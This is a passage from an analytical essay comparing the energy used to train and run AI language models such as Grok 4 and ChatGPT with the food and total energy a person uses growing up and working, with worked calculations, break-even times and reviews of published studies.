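But this division mixes electricity with primary energy. The American figure includes the energy lost in generating electricity, while Grok 4's 310 GWh is only the electricity entering the data centre.

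The remedy is to count the fuel on both sides. Epoch believes that mobile gas turbines supplied most of the power for Colossus during the training. If they turned 40 per cent of the gas into electricity:

310 GWh ÷ 0.40 = 775 GWh of gas

775 GWh ÷ 1,620 MWh = about 480 people

The same correction raises Ostrovsky's figure from a town of 4,000 to one of about 9,600. The 40 per cent efficiency is an assumption, and a high one if the turbines were small. At 30 per cent, the answer would be about 640 people. The correction also depends on where a model is trained. The Swiss supercomputer that trained Apertus uses hydropower, which burns no fuel, so dividing its electricity by 0.40 would make little physical sense.

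The food comparison has a similar mismatch, which can be corrected by using the 119 to 170 MWh of fuel behind an American child's meals. Dividing the 775 GWh of gas by these figures gives between 4,600 and 6,500 people, which is the closest comparison of the fuel behind the training with the fuel behind the meals.

| What counts for each person | What counts for Grok 4 | People raised to 20 per model |
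|---|---|---|
| The brain's energy, 3.5 MWh | Electricity, 310 GWh | about 89,000 |
| Food eaten, 17 MWh | Electricity, 310 GWh | about 18,000 |
| Fuel used to supply the food, 119 to 170 MWh | Gas burned, 775 GWh | 4,600 to 6,500 |
| All US energy use per person, 1,620 MWh | Gas burned, 775 GWh | about 480 |
| All US energy use per person, 1,620 MWh | Electricity, 310 GWh (mixed units) | about 190 |

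No published estimate for a frontier model supports the claim that training one takes less energy than raising one person. The doubts about Epoch's inputs don't change this, because Grok 4's true figure would have to be 18,000 times smaller than the estimate to match one person's food, and 480 times smaller to match an American's total energy use with fuel counted on both sides. The range derived for 2026 models equals the food energy of roughly 10,000 to 53,000 people. Adding research at MiniMax's share would raise the figure for Grok 4 alone to about 80,000 people. Whether a model makes up for this energy use by serving many more people than any human could is a separate question.

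GPT-3 comes closest to an exception, because its training took 1.3 GWh of electricity, less than the 1.6 GWh for an American upbringing. Someone relying on that 2020 figure could conclude that raising the person takes more energy, but only by comparing electricity with primary energy. Generating the electricity in a gas plant with 40 per cent efficiency would take about 3.3 GWh of fuel, as much energy as two American upbringings. If only food is counted for the person, the 1.3 GWh of electricity equals the energy needed to raise 76 people.

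Language models that took less energy to train than a person eats by the age of 20 are much smaller than the ones whose electricity use Altman was defending. The largest Noor model, with 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), accounted for 55 per cent of the 41.6 MWh, or about 23 MWh, which is still a third more than one person's food over those 20 years. The next largest has 6.7 billion parameters and learned from the same amount of text, so it should have taken about 12 MWh, less than the person eats in that time.

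## Spreading the training cost over a working life

Training Grok 4 took as much energy as about 18,000 people get from food by the age of 20, but those people could not answer as many questions as a popular chatbot. If each of them worked 2,000 hours a year and took five minutes over an answer, they would together give about 440 million answers a year, or 1.2 million a day. Giving a billion answers a day would take 15 million people, who would eat about 260 TWh of food by the age of 20. That is more than 800 times Epoch AI's figure of 310 GWh for the training run.

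The one-to-one ratio is misleading because a model can be copied. A developer trains it once and then runs as many copies as its chips allow, whereas every new person needs another 20 years of food. Epoch AI calls this the "train-once-deploy-many" property of AI and argues that it justifies spending far more on training one model than anyone could spend on one human. Training a frontier model often takes tens of thousands of GPUs, while each running copy needs only a few dozen.

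Amortisation accounts for the copying by spreading the training energy over all the answers the model gives, and the energy of a person's upbringing over all the answers she gives.

### The model's share

If Grok 4 stays in service for a year and answers a billion messages a day, each message carries this much of the training energy:

310 GWh ÷ (365 days × 1 billion messages) = 0.85 Wh

At ten million messages a day, the share is a hundred times larger:

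310 GWh ÷ (365 days × 10 million messages) = 85 Wh

A model's popularity therefore matters far more than the doubts about the 310 GWh.

Counting experiments and failed runs could multiply the training energy, and so each message's share of it, by as much as five. Replacing the model after six months doubles that share, because the energy is spread over half as many messages.

| Messages a day | Final run, one year | Final run, six months | With research (× 5), one year | With research (× 5), six months |
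|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 85 Wh | 170 Wh | 425 Wh | 850 Wh |
| 100 million | 8.5 Wh | 17 Wh | 42 Wh | 85 Wh |
| 1 billion | 0.85 Wh | 1.7 Wh | 4.2 Wh | 8.5 Wh |
| 2.5 billion | 0.34 Wh | 0.68 Wh | 1.7 Wh | 3.4 Wh |

Six months is not a pessimistic assumption. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) counts GPT-5 as OpenAI's flagship for only four months, from 7 August to 11 December 2025, when GPT-5.2 replaced it. The paper treats GPT-5.2 as a new model because it has a later knowledge cutoff and reportedly a new architecture. If GPT-5.2 did reuse much of GPT-5, the original training stayed in use for longer.

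### How many messages chatbots answer

ChatGPT passed a billion messages a day within two years of its launch in November 2022. By mid-2025 people were sending it over 2.5 billion a day, about 29,000 a second, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. The Harvard Gazette (2025) gives 2.6 billion for that July. Both articles report on the same research, *How People Use ChatGPT* by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), so the two figures are not independent.

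OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a newer daily count, but use has clearly grown. In mid-2025 ChatGPT had just over 700 million weekly users, who each sent about 3.6 messages a day. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives a figure of 1.2 billion weekly users, which at the same rate would mean 4.3 billion messages a day. This may be too low, because OpenAI also found that people send 50 per cent more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. In *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, Schwartz (2026) quotes OpenAI's Adam Fry as saying that ChatGPT's "search-like queries" alone now come to about a fifth of Google's volume.

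Grok has far fewer users than ChatGPT. Fortune (2026) reports 117 million, a monthly figure that Social Media Today traces to SpaceX's stock market filing. Any figure for the number of messages they send is a guess. If each user sends one a day, the final training run adds 7.3 Wh to each message when spread over a year. Only 1.9 million of the users pay, and if Grok 4 had served only those subscribers, at ten messages a day each, the run would have added 45 Wh per message. So a billion messages a day is too low an estimate for ChatGPT, while Grok probably handles between ten million and a billion.

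Ostrovsky puts the energy a free chatbot, the kind over 90 per cent of American AI users rely on, needs to answer a 100-word message at around 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy that went into developing the model. An American household would have to send more than 400 such messages a day to add 1 per cent to its electricity use. Ostrovsky's figure is compatible with the amortised figures, in which a training run the size of Grok 4's, spread over a year of ChatGPT's mid-2025 traffic, adds 0.34 Wh a message.

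OpenAI's total power use allows a rough check that includes the research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that the company had 0.6 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2024 and 1.9 GW a year later, and that it divided its 2025 computing about equally between inference and research, which here includes training. Taking the midpoint of 1.25 GW, and assuming that the chips averaged three quarters of full power:

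1.25 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.75 ÷ 2 = about 4,100 GWh for research and training

4,100 GWh ÷ (365 days × 2.5 billion messages) = 4.5 Wh per message

This is over seven times Ostrovsky's total, but it attributes to ChatGPT messages the energy used for research that also went into coding agents, video and models that OpenAI sells to other businesses. The same division would also give 4.5 Wh of inference per message, 13 times what Altman said an average query uses, so ordinary messages evidently account for only a small part of OpenAI's computing.

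A fairer rule assigns research energy to each product in proportion to the inference energy it uses. Since research and inference use equal amounts, this doubles Altman's 0.34 Wh query to 0.68 Wh. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that OpenAI's capacity figures probably leave out the inference Microsoft runs on its own cloud, which might add 25 per cent to the total. Including it would divide the same research energy over more inference and lower the query's total to 0.57 Wh. The match with Ostrovsky's 0.6 Wh is partly luck, but both methods give well under 1 Wh for a short message to a popular chatbot.

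### The person's share

For a person, the fixed cost is the 17 MWh of food eaten by the age of 20. If she then works for 40 years, she eats another 34 MWh during her career. At 2,000 working hours a year:

17 MWh + 34 MWh = 51 MWh

51 MWh ÷ 80,000 working hours = about 640 Wh per hour

640 Wh × 5 ÷ 60 = 53 Wh for a five-minute answer

Upbringing accounts for about 18 of the 53 Wh. Her body uses 8 Wh during the five minutes, and the remaining 27 Wh is a share of the food energy she uses during nights, evenings and weekends. The calculation counts all her food toward her work, which is debatable, since she would eat even without a job. It also assumes long working hours. At 1,500 hours a year, each working hour would account for 850 Wh.

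Her 80,000 hours allow 960,000 five-minute answers. A chatbot that receives a billion messages a day gets through that many in 83 seconds.

### How many answers repay the training

Dividing the training energy by the energy of one human answer gives the number of answers at which the two totals match:

310 GWh ÷ 53 Wh = about 6 billion answers

After roughly 6 billion answers, people doing the same work would have used as much energy in food as the training run used in electricity. Inference barely changes this number, because the model uses 0.34 Wh per answer, less than 1 per cent of the 53 Wh a person uses. A model answering a billion messages a day would reach that number in six days. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume it would take less than two and a half days, and at ten million messages a day about 19 months.

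The number of answers needed to offset Grok 4's training energy also depends on what we count. If we count only the person's brain, running at 20 W for 60 years, each answer uses 11 Wh and the number rises to 28 billion. If we count fuel on both sides, the number falls to about 1.5 to 2.1 billion for an American. Generating the training electricity at 40 per cent efficiency takes 775 GWh of gas, which equals the fuel used to supply the food for that many answers.

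### Where the result could fail

A little-used model takes more training energy per answer than a person does. At ten million messages a day for a year, the final training run works out to 85 Wh per message, compared with 53 Wh for the person. Matching the person's figure within a year takes 16 million five-minute answers a day. That threshold rises to 80 million if research brings the total to five times the energy of the final run, and to 160 million if a new model also replaces the old one after six months. ChatGPT is far above all three thresholds. Grok, at one message per monthly user per day, would exceed the first two but not the third.

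The best argument for a little-used model is that it may do bigger jobs. If each request replaced an hour of human work (640 Wh), about 480 million requests would offset the energy used in the final training run, which would take 48 days at ten million requests a day. But longer jobs also need far more inference energy, so the comparison must include that as well as the amortised training energy.

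Popular models have the reverse problem, since many messages would take a person much less than five minutes. Chatterji and colleagues found that over 70 per cent of ChatGPT use had nothing to do with work. The rest came to at most 750 million messages a day in mid-2025, which would still recover the energy used in the final training run in about eight days if each message replaced five minutes' work. At a billion messages a day, the 0.85 Wh share equals what a person uses in five seconds of working time, so an average message has to replace at least five seconds of work. Including research and assuming a six-month life raises this to 48 seconds, which is no longer trivial for a chatbot that people often use for small talk or a quick fact.

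<br>

Someone could also object that a person does much besides answering questions, so it seems odd to count her whole upbringing toward her job. Dividing the 51 MWh among all her waking hours from age 20 to 60, at 16 a day, reduces the energy for a five-minute answer to 18 Wh. A model would then need to give 17 billion answers to make up for its training energy, or 38 billion if we count only the 8 Wh her body uses while answering. At a billion messages a day, it would reach the higher figure in 38 days. The objection is decisive only for models with modest use, unless we count none of her food toward the work.

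The hardest objection is that a developer keeps training new models, whereas a person keeps learning on the same 100 W, and the 51 MWh already includes the energy for that. Financially, this is a serious problem. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's release, and made only about $2 billion in gross profit during the model's four months as flagship. They describe frontier models as "rapidly-depreciating infrastructure".

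The energy test is easier to pass because it compares training with a person's food rather than with what users pay. People also need successors, but only every 40 years or so, and each successor starts from birth. Some of the research behind a model carries over to the next one, so it is too strict to spread all of it over only four months.

Still, suppose we do write it off, and take the top of the range derived for a 2026 model, 900 GWh, with research multiplying it by five:

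900 GWh × 5 ÷ (122 days × 4.3 billion messages) = 8.6 Wh per message

This is about a sixth of the person's 53 Wh, so a model as popular as ChatGPT passes even then, if its average message replaces at least 48 seconds of work. That margin may not last, because training energy has been growing about threefold a year, while ChatGPT's weekly users grew by only 70 per cent in the 14 months to September 2026. If both trends continued and each user sent no more messages than now, the training share would nearly double every year and reach 53 Wh in about three years. Models would then have to take on longer pieces of work to justify their training energy.

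## Energy per answer once training is over

The comparison Altman calls fair leaves out training and counts only the energy a trained model and an educated adult each use to answer the same question. Several estimates now exist for the model, at least for ordinary chat. The person's energy is their power use multiplied by the time they take to answer.

### What a chat answer uses

In June 2025, Altman said that the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh, but he didn't give a method. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* that this makes it impossible to know which equipment the figure covers. Altman also didn't say whether "average" meant the mean or the median, or how long the answer was.

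Elsworth and colleagues at Google measured the machines that run its Gemini assistant and report a median of 0.24 Wh per text prompt for May 2025. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh, the servers' ordinary processors and memory used 0.06 Wh, and idle machines and data-centre overheads such as cooling used 0.02 Wh each. The figure leaves out training, the internet connection and the user's own device. Counting only the AI chips in Google's most efficient data centres would have given 0.10 Wh.

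Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues at Microsoft simulated the energy used per query in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025). They took the published speeds of three open models with more than 200 billion parameters, running on H100 servers, and varied the answer length, server power and cooling. The median simulated query used 0.31 Wh, and half used between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. These figures include whole servers and cooling but not idle machines.

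Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) shows how an outsider can get a similar number from a few assumptions. It considers a 500-token answer from GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that language models read and write, and 500 of them make about 400 words.) The model performs about two calculations per token for each parameter it uses, which Epoch AI puts at 100 billion:

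500 tokens × 2 × 100 billion = 100 trillion calculations

100 trillion ÷ (989 trillion per second × 10%) = about 1 second on one H100

1,500 W × 70% × 1 second = 1,050 joules, or about 0.3 Wh

The 10 per cent is a rough guess at how much of its theoretical speed a chip reaches when answering questions. The 1,500 W includes the chip's share of the power used by the server and the building. Other plausible inputs would give anything from 0.1 to 4 Wh.

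All four figures date from 2025, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a newer one for energy. When Altman returned to the subject in September 2026, he gave a figure from memory for water instead, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water*. In late August, OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* had reported that the company's own chip delivers more throughput per kilowatt. That should lower the energy used per answer, but it is not a per-answer figure.

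Companies also do not disclose how their models differ in energy use. According to Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026), researchers estimate that larger models such as Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's Sol use nearly four times as much energy on average as the smaller Haiku and Terra. The estimates come from the Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, which matches each closed model to open ones that perform similarly on known hardware. The dashboard assumes the same number of tokens for every model, so a model that tends to write long answers would use more energy than its ranking suggests.

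Google cut the energy used by its median prompt 33-fold in the year to May 2025, so the same answer may well use less energy today. But models now often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they reply, which increases the energy used per answer.

### Reasoning answers and agents

*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) describes the broadest collection of estimates, a database of 134 published figures, adjusted where possible to include chips, servers and cooling but exclude idle machines. Its reference value for a short chat answer is 0.34 Wh, with a range of 0.16 to 0.99 Wh. This matches Altman's figure but doesn't confirm it, because the reference value is the median of seven estimates and the middle one appears to be Altman's own. The five estimates for mainstream chat services support his figure better, because they used different methods and all lie between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh.

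In a reasoning answer, the model first writes out a long chain of working that the user mostly doesn't see. The reference value for such an answer is 4.7 Wh, with a range of 1.1 to 34 Wh. Nine of the ten estimates behind these figures come from a single modelling study. The tenth, from Oviedo and colleagues, is 3.91 Wh for answers with a median length of 5,000 tokens.

The largest figures are for coding agents, models that carry out a programming task in many steps, reading files, editing them and running tests. Bahi gives 150 Wh for one task (60 to 290 Wh) and 2,150 Wh for a developer's full day of using agents (1,200 to 5,900 Wh).

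The evidence for these two figures is very thin. It consists of two analysts' logs of their own use, and the 150 Wh is a single estimate. The analysts multiplied their token counts by an energy per token derived from other estimates, and nobody metered the electricity. Much of the doubt concerns how much energy an agent uses to re-read its growing record of the task at every step. Providers store a processed copy of the record to reduce that energy, but none discloses how much it saves. One of the analysts, Zeke Hausfather, allows for re-reading to take from 1 to 25 per cent of the energy of reading new text. For a single session with an agent, the two estimates are 41 and 600 Wh.

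In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) metered a whole server's electricity while an agent worked on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. The agent used an open model with 27 billion parameters. Each task took 2,989 kJ, or 830 Wh, which is over five times Bahi's figure, although the model is much smaller than the leading ones.

However, their server handled one request at a time. A chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory for every token it produces, so commercial services use batching, which lets each fetch serve many users at once. On the same server, maths problems run singly used 29.8 joules per token, while batched chat used 0.92 joules, or 32 times less. If batching helped the agent as much, a task would take 26 Wh. That is probably too low, since the chips also sat idle while the agent ran tests, and the long record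 of each task leaves less memory for other users. The measurement is therefore compatible with 150 Wh, but also with figures several times higher or lower.

### Why a typical answer misleads

Most of the chat figures describe a typical request, and typical requests account for only a small part of the electricity. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, simulated six kinds of request on four plausible designs for a frontier model. The median was 0.297 Wh, close to the companies' figures, although they had not adjusted the simulation to match. The mean was 0.797 Wh, 2.7 times the median.

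A small number of demanding requests raise the average well above the median. The tenth of requests that used the most energy accounted for 57.8 per cent of the total, and the top hundredth alone accounted for 22.6 per cent. A general chat request used 0.26 Wh on average and a hard problem 5.5 Wh. Multiplying the median by 100 requests gives 30 Wh, but the expected total is 80 Wh. One prompt can also trigger several requests that the user doesn't see. Garland and Heneghan calculate that, for an Australian university at present levels of use, multiplying a typical figure by the number of prompts misses about 70 per cent of the electricity.

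Google's median is especially insensitive to demanding requests because of how it is calculated. Elsworth and colleagues rank the models behind Gemini by average energy per prompt, find the one that answers the middle prompt, and report that model's average. Every model above it in the ranking could use ten times as much energy and the result would still be 0.24 Wh. The researchers chose the median because a few extreme prompts can distort a mean. That is a good reason when telling ordinary users how much energy an ordinary prompt uses, but it makes the median a poor basis for deciding whether AI as a whole has become more efficient than people.

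Oviedo and colleagues calculate that a billion queries a day would use 0.7 GWh daily, or 0.7 Wh each. This is more than twice their median estimate per query, partly because the total includes spare capacity. If a tenth of the queries were long reasoning queries, the average would rise to 1.7 Wh.

The 57.8 per cent depends on how common each kind of request is, and Garland and Heneghan chose their mixture for illustration. ChatGPT's real mixture could be more or less skewed. If Altman's 0.34 Wh is a true mean, it already includes the demanding requests. Human work is skewed too, since a few questions take people weeks. The comparison is therefore more informative when made for one kind of task at a time.

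### Break-even time

Dividing the energy of an AI answer by a person's power gives the time she can work before she has used as much energy as the AI:

break-even time = energy of the AI answer ÷ power of the person

A short answer takes 0.34 Wh and the whole body uses 100 W, so the formula gives 0.34 Wh ÷ 100 W = 0.0034 hours, or about 12 seconds. If she would need longer than that to answer, the AI uses less energy. The table applies the formula to Bahi's reference values for the brain alone, the whole body, and the body with a 30 W laptop.

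| AI task | Energy | Brain (20 W) | Body (100 W) | Body and laptop (130 W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 0.34 Wh | 61 seconds | 12 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 Wh | 14 minutes | 3 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Coding-agent task | 150 Wh | 7.5 hours | 1.5 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Developer's day of agents | 2,150 Wh | 108 hours | 21.5 hours | 16.5 hours |

A 200-word email declining an invitation takes five minutes to type at 40 words a minute, so the writer and her laptop use 10.8 Wh, about 32 times the model's 0.34 Wh. Even her brain alone uses 1.7 Wh. Someone who takes two seconds to recall a fact they already know, such as the capital of Peru, uses only 0.06 Wh, though a model's one-word reply would also take much less than 0.34 Wh.

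The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition that developers often use to test reasoning models, allows three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes each. In 12 minutes a contestant's body uses 20 Wh, over four times the 4.7 Wh a reasoning model uses per answer. Her brain alone uses 4 Wh, slightly less than the model, so whether she or the model uses less energy depends on whether the comparison counts her whole body or only her brain.

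A programmer and her laptop use 390 Wh if she takes three hours to fix a bug, and 87 Wh if she takes 40 minutes. The agent uses 150 Wh, so she and her laptop use less energy if she finishes in under 69 minutes. Such fixes are common. The programmers who screened SWE-bench Verified judged that most of its bugs would take an experienced colleague under an hour. If she uses a desktop computer and monitors drawing 150 W instead of the laptop, her break-even time falls to 36 minutes.

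A developer who uses agents all day still works all day herself. She and her laptop use 1,040 Wh in eight hours, and the agents bring the total to 3,190 Wh. Her energy use per task falls only if she finishes more than about three times as much work as she would have done alone.

Models can process long documents with much less energy than people use to read them. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o needs almost 40 Wh to process a 200-page document, which is what a person uses in 24 minutes. A person reading at two minutes a page would need nearly seven hours and 670 Wh.

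Altman's "probably" is therefore right for most written answers, even if a chat message actually uses several times 0.34 Wh. Using Garland and Heneghan's mean of 0.797 Wh instead raises the break-even time for the whole body from 12 to 29 seconds, still less than most people need to write a paragraph. The result is less certain for reasoning answers, which use 1.1 to 34 Wh and have break-even times of 40 seconds to 20 minutes. For agents, either the AI or the person could use less energy.

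The break-even times compare electricity with food energy. Counting the fuel used to generate the electricity and produce the food would shorten the short answer's break-even time from 12 seconds to three or four, assuming gas-fired electricity and an American diet. Counting only the extra watt the brain uses during concentration would lengthen it to about 20 minutes.

### Energy per word, and the energy of learning

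Comparing energy per word avoids having to decide how long an answer should be. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, a review of computing inspired by the brain, starts from ordinary conversation, at about 200 words a minute:

20 W × 60 seconds ÷ 200 words = 6 joules per word

He counts the brain's full 20 W because a person can't switch off the brain's other functions while talking. He then converts published measurements of 12 language models to energy per word, assuming two tokens per word, and finds that they use clearly less than 6 joules per word when running efficiently.

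The difference in energy per word between a model and a person speaking can be small. Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh per answer is 1,224 joules, so an answer of 225 words would take 5.4 joules per word. But speech is about the fastest way for a person to produce words. At a typing speed of 40 words a minute, the brain uses 30 joules per word and the whole body uses 150.

The models' advantage depends on batching. Olin-Ammentorp describes the energy per token, when a chip handles b requests together, as roughly:

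m + k ÷ b

Here k is the energy needed to load the model's parameters once, and m is the energy that each request adds. When a model serves only one person, all of k goes to that person's request. At two tokens per word, Luo and colleagues' server used 1.8 joules per word for batched chat and 60 joules per word for a single maths problem, ten times the brain's figure for speech. The brain needs no batching because it follows one conversation at a time. A large model run at home for one person could therefore use more energy per word than a brain, even though ChatGPT would use less.

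Olin-Ammentorp also compares the energy used by single operations, and the brain does better on this measure. He estimates that it handles 3.5 to 35 trillion signals between nerve cells per second for each watt, while most of the 170 AI chips he surveys manage fewer than 3.5 trillion calculations. He concedes that treating a nerve signal as one multiplication is reductive. Energy per word is more relevant to Altman's claim, since users want answers rather than operations.

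People have a much larger advantage in learning. Olin-Ammentorp calculates that 25 years of human life, at 100 W for the whole body, take as much energy as training a model with 10 billion parameters:

100 W × 24 hours × 365 days × 25 years = 22 MWh

This agrees well with the figure for Noor, the Arabic model whose 13-billion-parameter version took about 23 MWh to train. A model of that size is far less capable than today's leading ones, which took thousands of times more energy to train. Altman's comparison excludes these differences in capability and energy, as well as differences in how people and models learn. A person can learn something in the morning and use it in the afternoon, while a model can use new information in its prompt but needs more training to change its parameters.

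### Wrong answers and the time spent checking

The break-even times assume that the AI does the job as well as the person would. A wrong answer uses as much electricity as a right one, so energy per correct answer is a better measure when there is a clear standard for correctness.

In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) tested 86 open models on seven sets of problems. Those that scored above 80 per cent on AIME used between 1.5 and 50 Wh per correct answer, depending on the model and the hardware. These figures cover only the graphics chips. Multiplying by 1.7, Google's ratio of total energy to chip energy, gives about 2.6 to 85 Wh. A human contestant who solved all 15 problems in three hours would use 20 Wh per correct answer, and one who solved five would use 60 Wh. The most efficient models use less energy per correct answer than either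 contestant, while the least efficient use more than both.

Using more energy doesn't reliably produce better answers. Switching on a model's reasoning mode multiplied its energy use by about 3.7 on average, and the improvement in score depended strongly on the model. In each of the three size classes Yang and Armour compared, at least one model without reasoning came within five points of the top score while using a sixth to a quarter of the energy.

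Outside an exam, somebody has to find out whether the answer is right. Let E be the energy of the AI's attempt, P the power of the person and her laptop, and t the time she would need to do the job herself. Let c be the time she spends writing the request and checking the result, and p the chance that the result is good enough. If she does the job herself whenever the AI fails, the totals are:

- with AI: E + P × c + (1 − p) × P × t
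- without AI: P × t

The AI saves energy only if t, the time a person would need to do the task unaided, is greater than (E ÷ P + c) ÷ p. Here E is the model's energy per answer, P is the power used while the person works, c is the time she spends on the request and on checking the answer, and p is the share of answers that are usable. For the email, suppose c is 90 seconds and nine drafts in ten are usable. The break-even time then rises from 9 seconds to 110. Her 90 seconds use over 3 Wh, almost ten times what the model uses, so making the model more efficient would hardly affect the total. The AI still saves energy, because she would have taken five minutes to write the email herself.

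Agent tasks have a smaller margin. If instructions and review take half an hour and four attempts in five succeed, the break-even time rises from 69 minutes to just over two hours. If only half succeed, it is 3.3 hours. Under the formula, AI can't save any energy when c is as long as t, however efficient the model is. This may happen with a legal summary if checking it means reading every case it cites. Software can take less human time to check because automatic tests do some of the checking.

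### Tasks that take people days

Models can now complete much longer tasks than a typical bug fix. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports horizons of up to 27 hours for publicly available models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

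In 27 hours of work, a person's brain uses 540 Wh and her body 2,700 Wh, or 3,510 Wh with the laptop. An agent could therefore use a great deal of electricity and still come out ahead. If half its attempts succeed, and she spends three hours on instructions and checking, the most it can use per attempt is:

130 W × (0.5 × 27 hours − 3 hours) = 1,365 Wh

This is nine times Bahi's figure for an agent task, but a task of this length may well need more than nine times the energy. A time horizon measures whether a model succeeds, not how much electricity it uses. Bahi found no published measurements from any provider of the closed frontier models that people use as agents. A proper comparison would need the number of tokens an agent writes, reads and re-reads on a task that takes a human a known amount of time, the energy used for each on the provider's machines, and the electricity used by the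 programs and tests the agent runs. It would also need to count failed attempts.

The energy used for re-reading could decide the comparison on its own. Simon Couch, the other analyst whose logs Bahi uses, estimates that a model uses 390 Wh for every million tokens of new text it reads and 39 Wh for every million it re-reads. At that rate, 1,365 Wh would cover 35 million re-read tokens, or 350 steps by an agent that re-reads a 100,000-token record of its work at each step. Across Hausfather's range, the same energy would last between 140 and 3,500 steps.

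## Studies that compared people and AI on the same task

Break-even times combine separate estimates for the AI and the person. Some researchers have instead compared the two directly on the same task, and their results differ on which has the lower environmental impact. Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024), in *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI*, found that AI emitted 130 to 1,500 times less carbon per page of text than a human writer, and 310 to 2,900 times less per image than an illustrator. Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models*, found that AI's impact was 3.4 to 4,400 times lower. But Cheung, Kaul and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Carbon Footprint in Manual vs. LLM-Assisted Code Development*, found that work assisted by GPT-4 emitted about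 20 to 44 times more carbon than manual work on problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests.

All three studies used models that are now old, so none of these multiples describes a current system. GPT-3, which Tomlinson and colleagues used for their ChatGPT figures, dates from 2020, GPT-4 from 2023 and Ren's Llama 3 from 2024. The studies disagree mainly because they attributed different amounts to the person, not because of the models' age.

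### One page of writing

Tomlinson and colleagues didn't time any writers. They took a US resident's yearly greenhouse gas emissions, about 15 tonnes of CO₂e (carbon dioxide plus other gases, converted to the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect), and assumed that an hour of writing emits as much as any other hour of the year. For the writing speed they used 300 words an hour, which a magazine article gives as Mark Twain's rate and typical of authors. A page of 250 words then works out as follows:

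15,000 kg ÷ 8,760 hours = 1.7 kg per hour

250 words ÷ 300 words per hour = 0.83 hours

1.7 kg × 0.83 = about 1,400 g for the page

For ChatGPT, they supposed that OpenAI retrained GPT-3 every month and answered ten million queries a day, and added an informal online estimate for running each query:

552 tonnes of training emissions ÷ 300 million queries = 1.84 g

1.84 g + 0.38 g = 2.2 g per query

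If one query produces one page, the writer emits about 640 times as much as ChatGPT. The published ratio is 1,100, and the other writing ratios are also at least 1.5 times what the printed inputs give. The calculation may have used more than a page of text per query. Even with the lower ratios, ChatGPT emits less than the writer, including a writer in India, who emits about 180 g per page.

Twain's pace is a better estimate for a novelist than for an office worker. Someone typing 40 words a minute would finish the page in about six minutes and emit 180 g in the United States, still about 80 times as much as ChatGPT. Counting the time a person spends writing the query and waiting for the reply makes a bigger difference, lowering the ratio from 640 to 44. Tomlinson and colleagues calculate that the person emits 30 g during the minute of writing and four seconds of waiting, about 15 times as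 much as the AI, but they leave this out of their ratios. They also leave out revision because, they argue, both kinds of text need it.

The image comparison uses the same hourly emissions. An average commission costs $200 and illustrators charge $62.50 an hour, which implies 3.2 hours of work and 5,500 g of emissions for an American. The AI figures are rougher. For DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image model, the comparison reuses ChatGPT's 2.2 g. For Midjourney, a rival, it relies on a remark by the company's chief executive, David Holz, that an image might take "five or 10 or 50" thousand trillion operations. Taking the highest number gives 1.9 g, which excludes emissions from training.

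A commissioned illustration that meets a client's specification is also a different product from a single generated image. Even so, generating 100 images and choosing one would emit 190 g, compared with 690 g for an illustrator in India, not counting the emissions of the person choosing.

### How much of a person's life to count

Ren and colleagues, who include three of the earlier study's four authors, also assumed that a person writes 300 words an hour. Their energy comparison counted only the writer's household electricity, which is much less than the earlier study counted. The average American uses 4,437 kWh of household electricity a year, or 0.85 kWh in the 1.67 hours needed to write a 500-word page. That is 44 times the 0.0195 kWh that Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, used for the same page. Counting all the energy an American uses, including transport and industry, would raise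 the ratio to about 860.

They defend attributing a worker's general footprint to her work by arguing that an employer is "effectively renting a portion of that person's life". A salary pays for more than the calories burned in typing, and they think environmental accounts should follow the same principle. A separate objection is that those emissions might continue without the job.

They repeated the comparison for India and for Gemma-2B-it, a small Google model. The table shows how many times more the person used, emitted or cost.

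| | Llama, US writer | Llama, Indian writer | Gemma, US writer | Gemma, Indian writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 44 | 3.4 | 3,500 | 280 |
| Carbon | 53 | 13 | 4,400 | 1,100 |
| Water | 40 | 9.1 | 3,300 | 760 |
| Cost | 150 | 16 | 1,200 | 130 |

The choice of model explains most of the range in energy, because Gemma used about an eightieth as much as Llama. A model with 2 billion parameters is unlikely to write as good a page as one with 70 billion, but the comparison treats the pages as equal. (The cost rows use OpenAI's prices instead, set against minimum wages.)

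The difference between the countries comes from household electricity, which averages about 500 W per person in the United States and 40 W in India. If we count only the writer's food, at 100 W, she uses 167 Wh to write the page in either country, and the ratio for Llama is 8.6.

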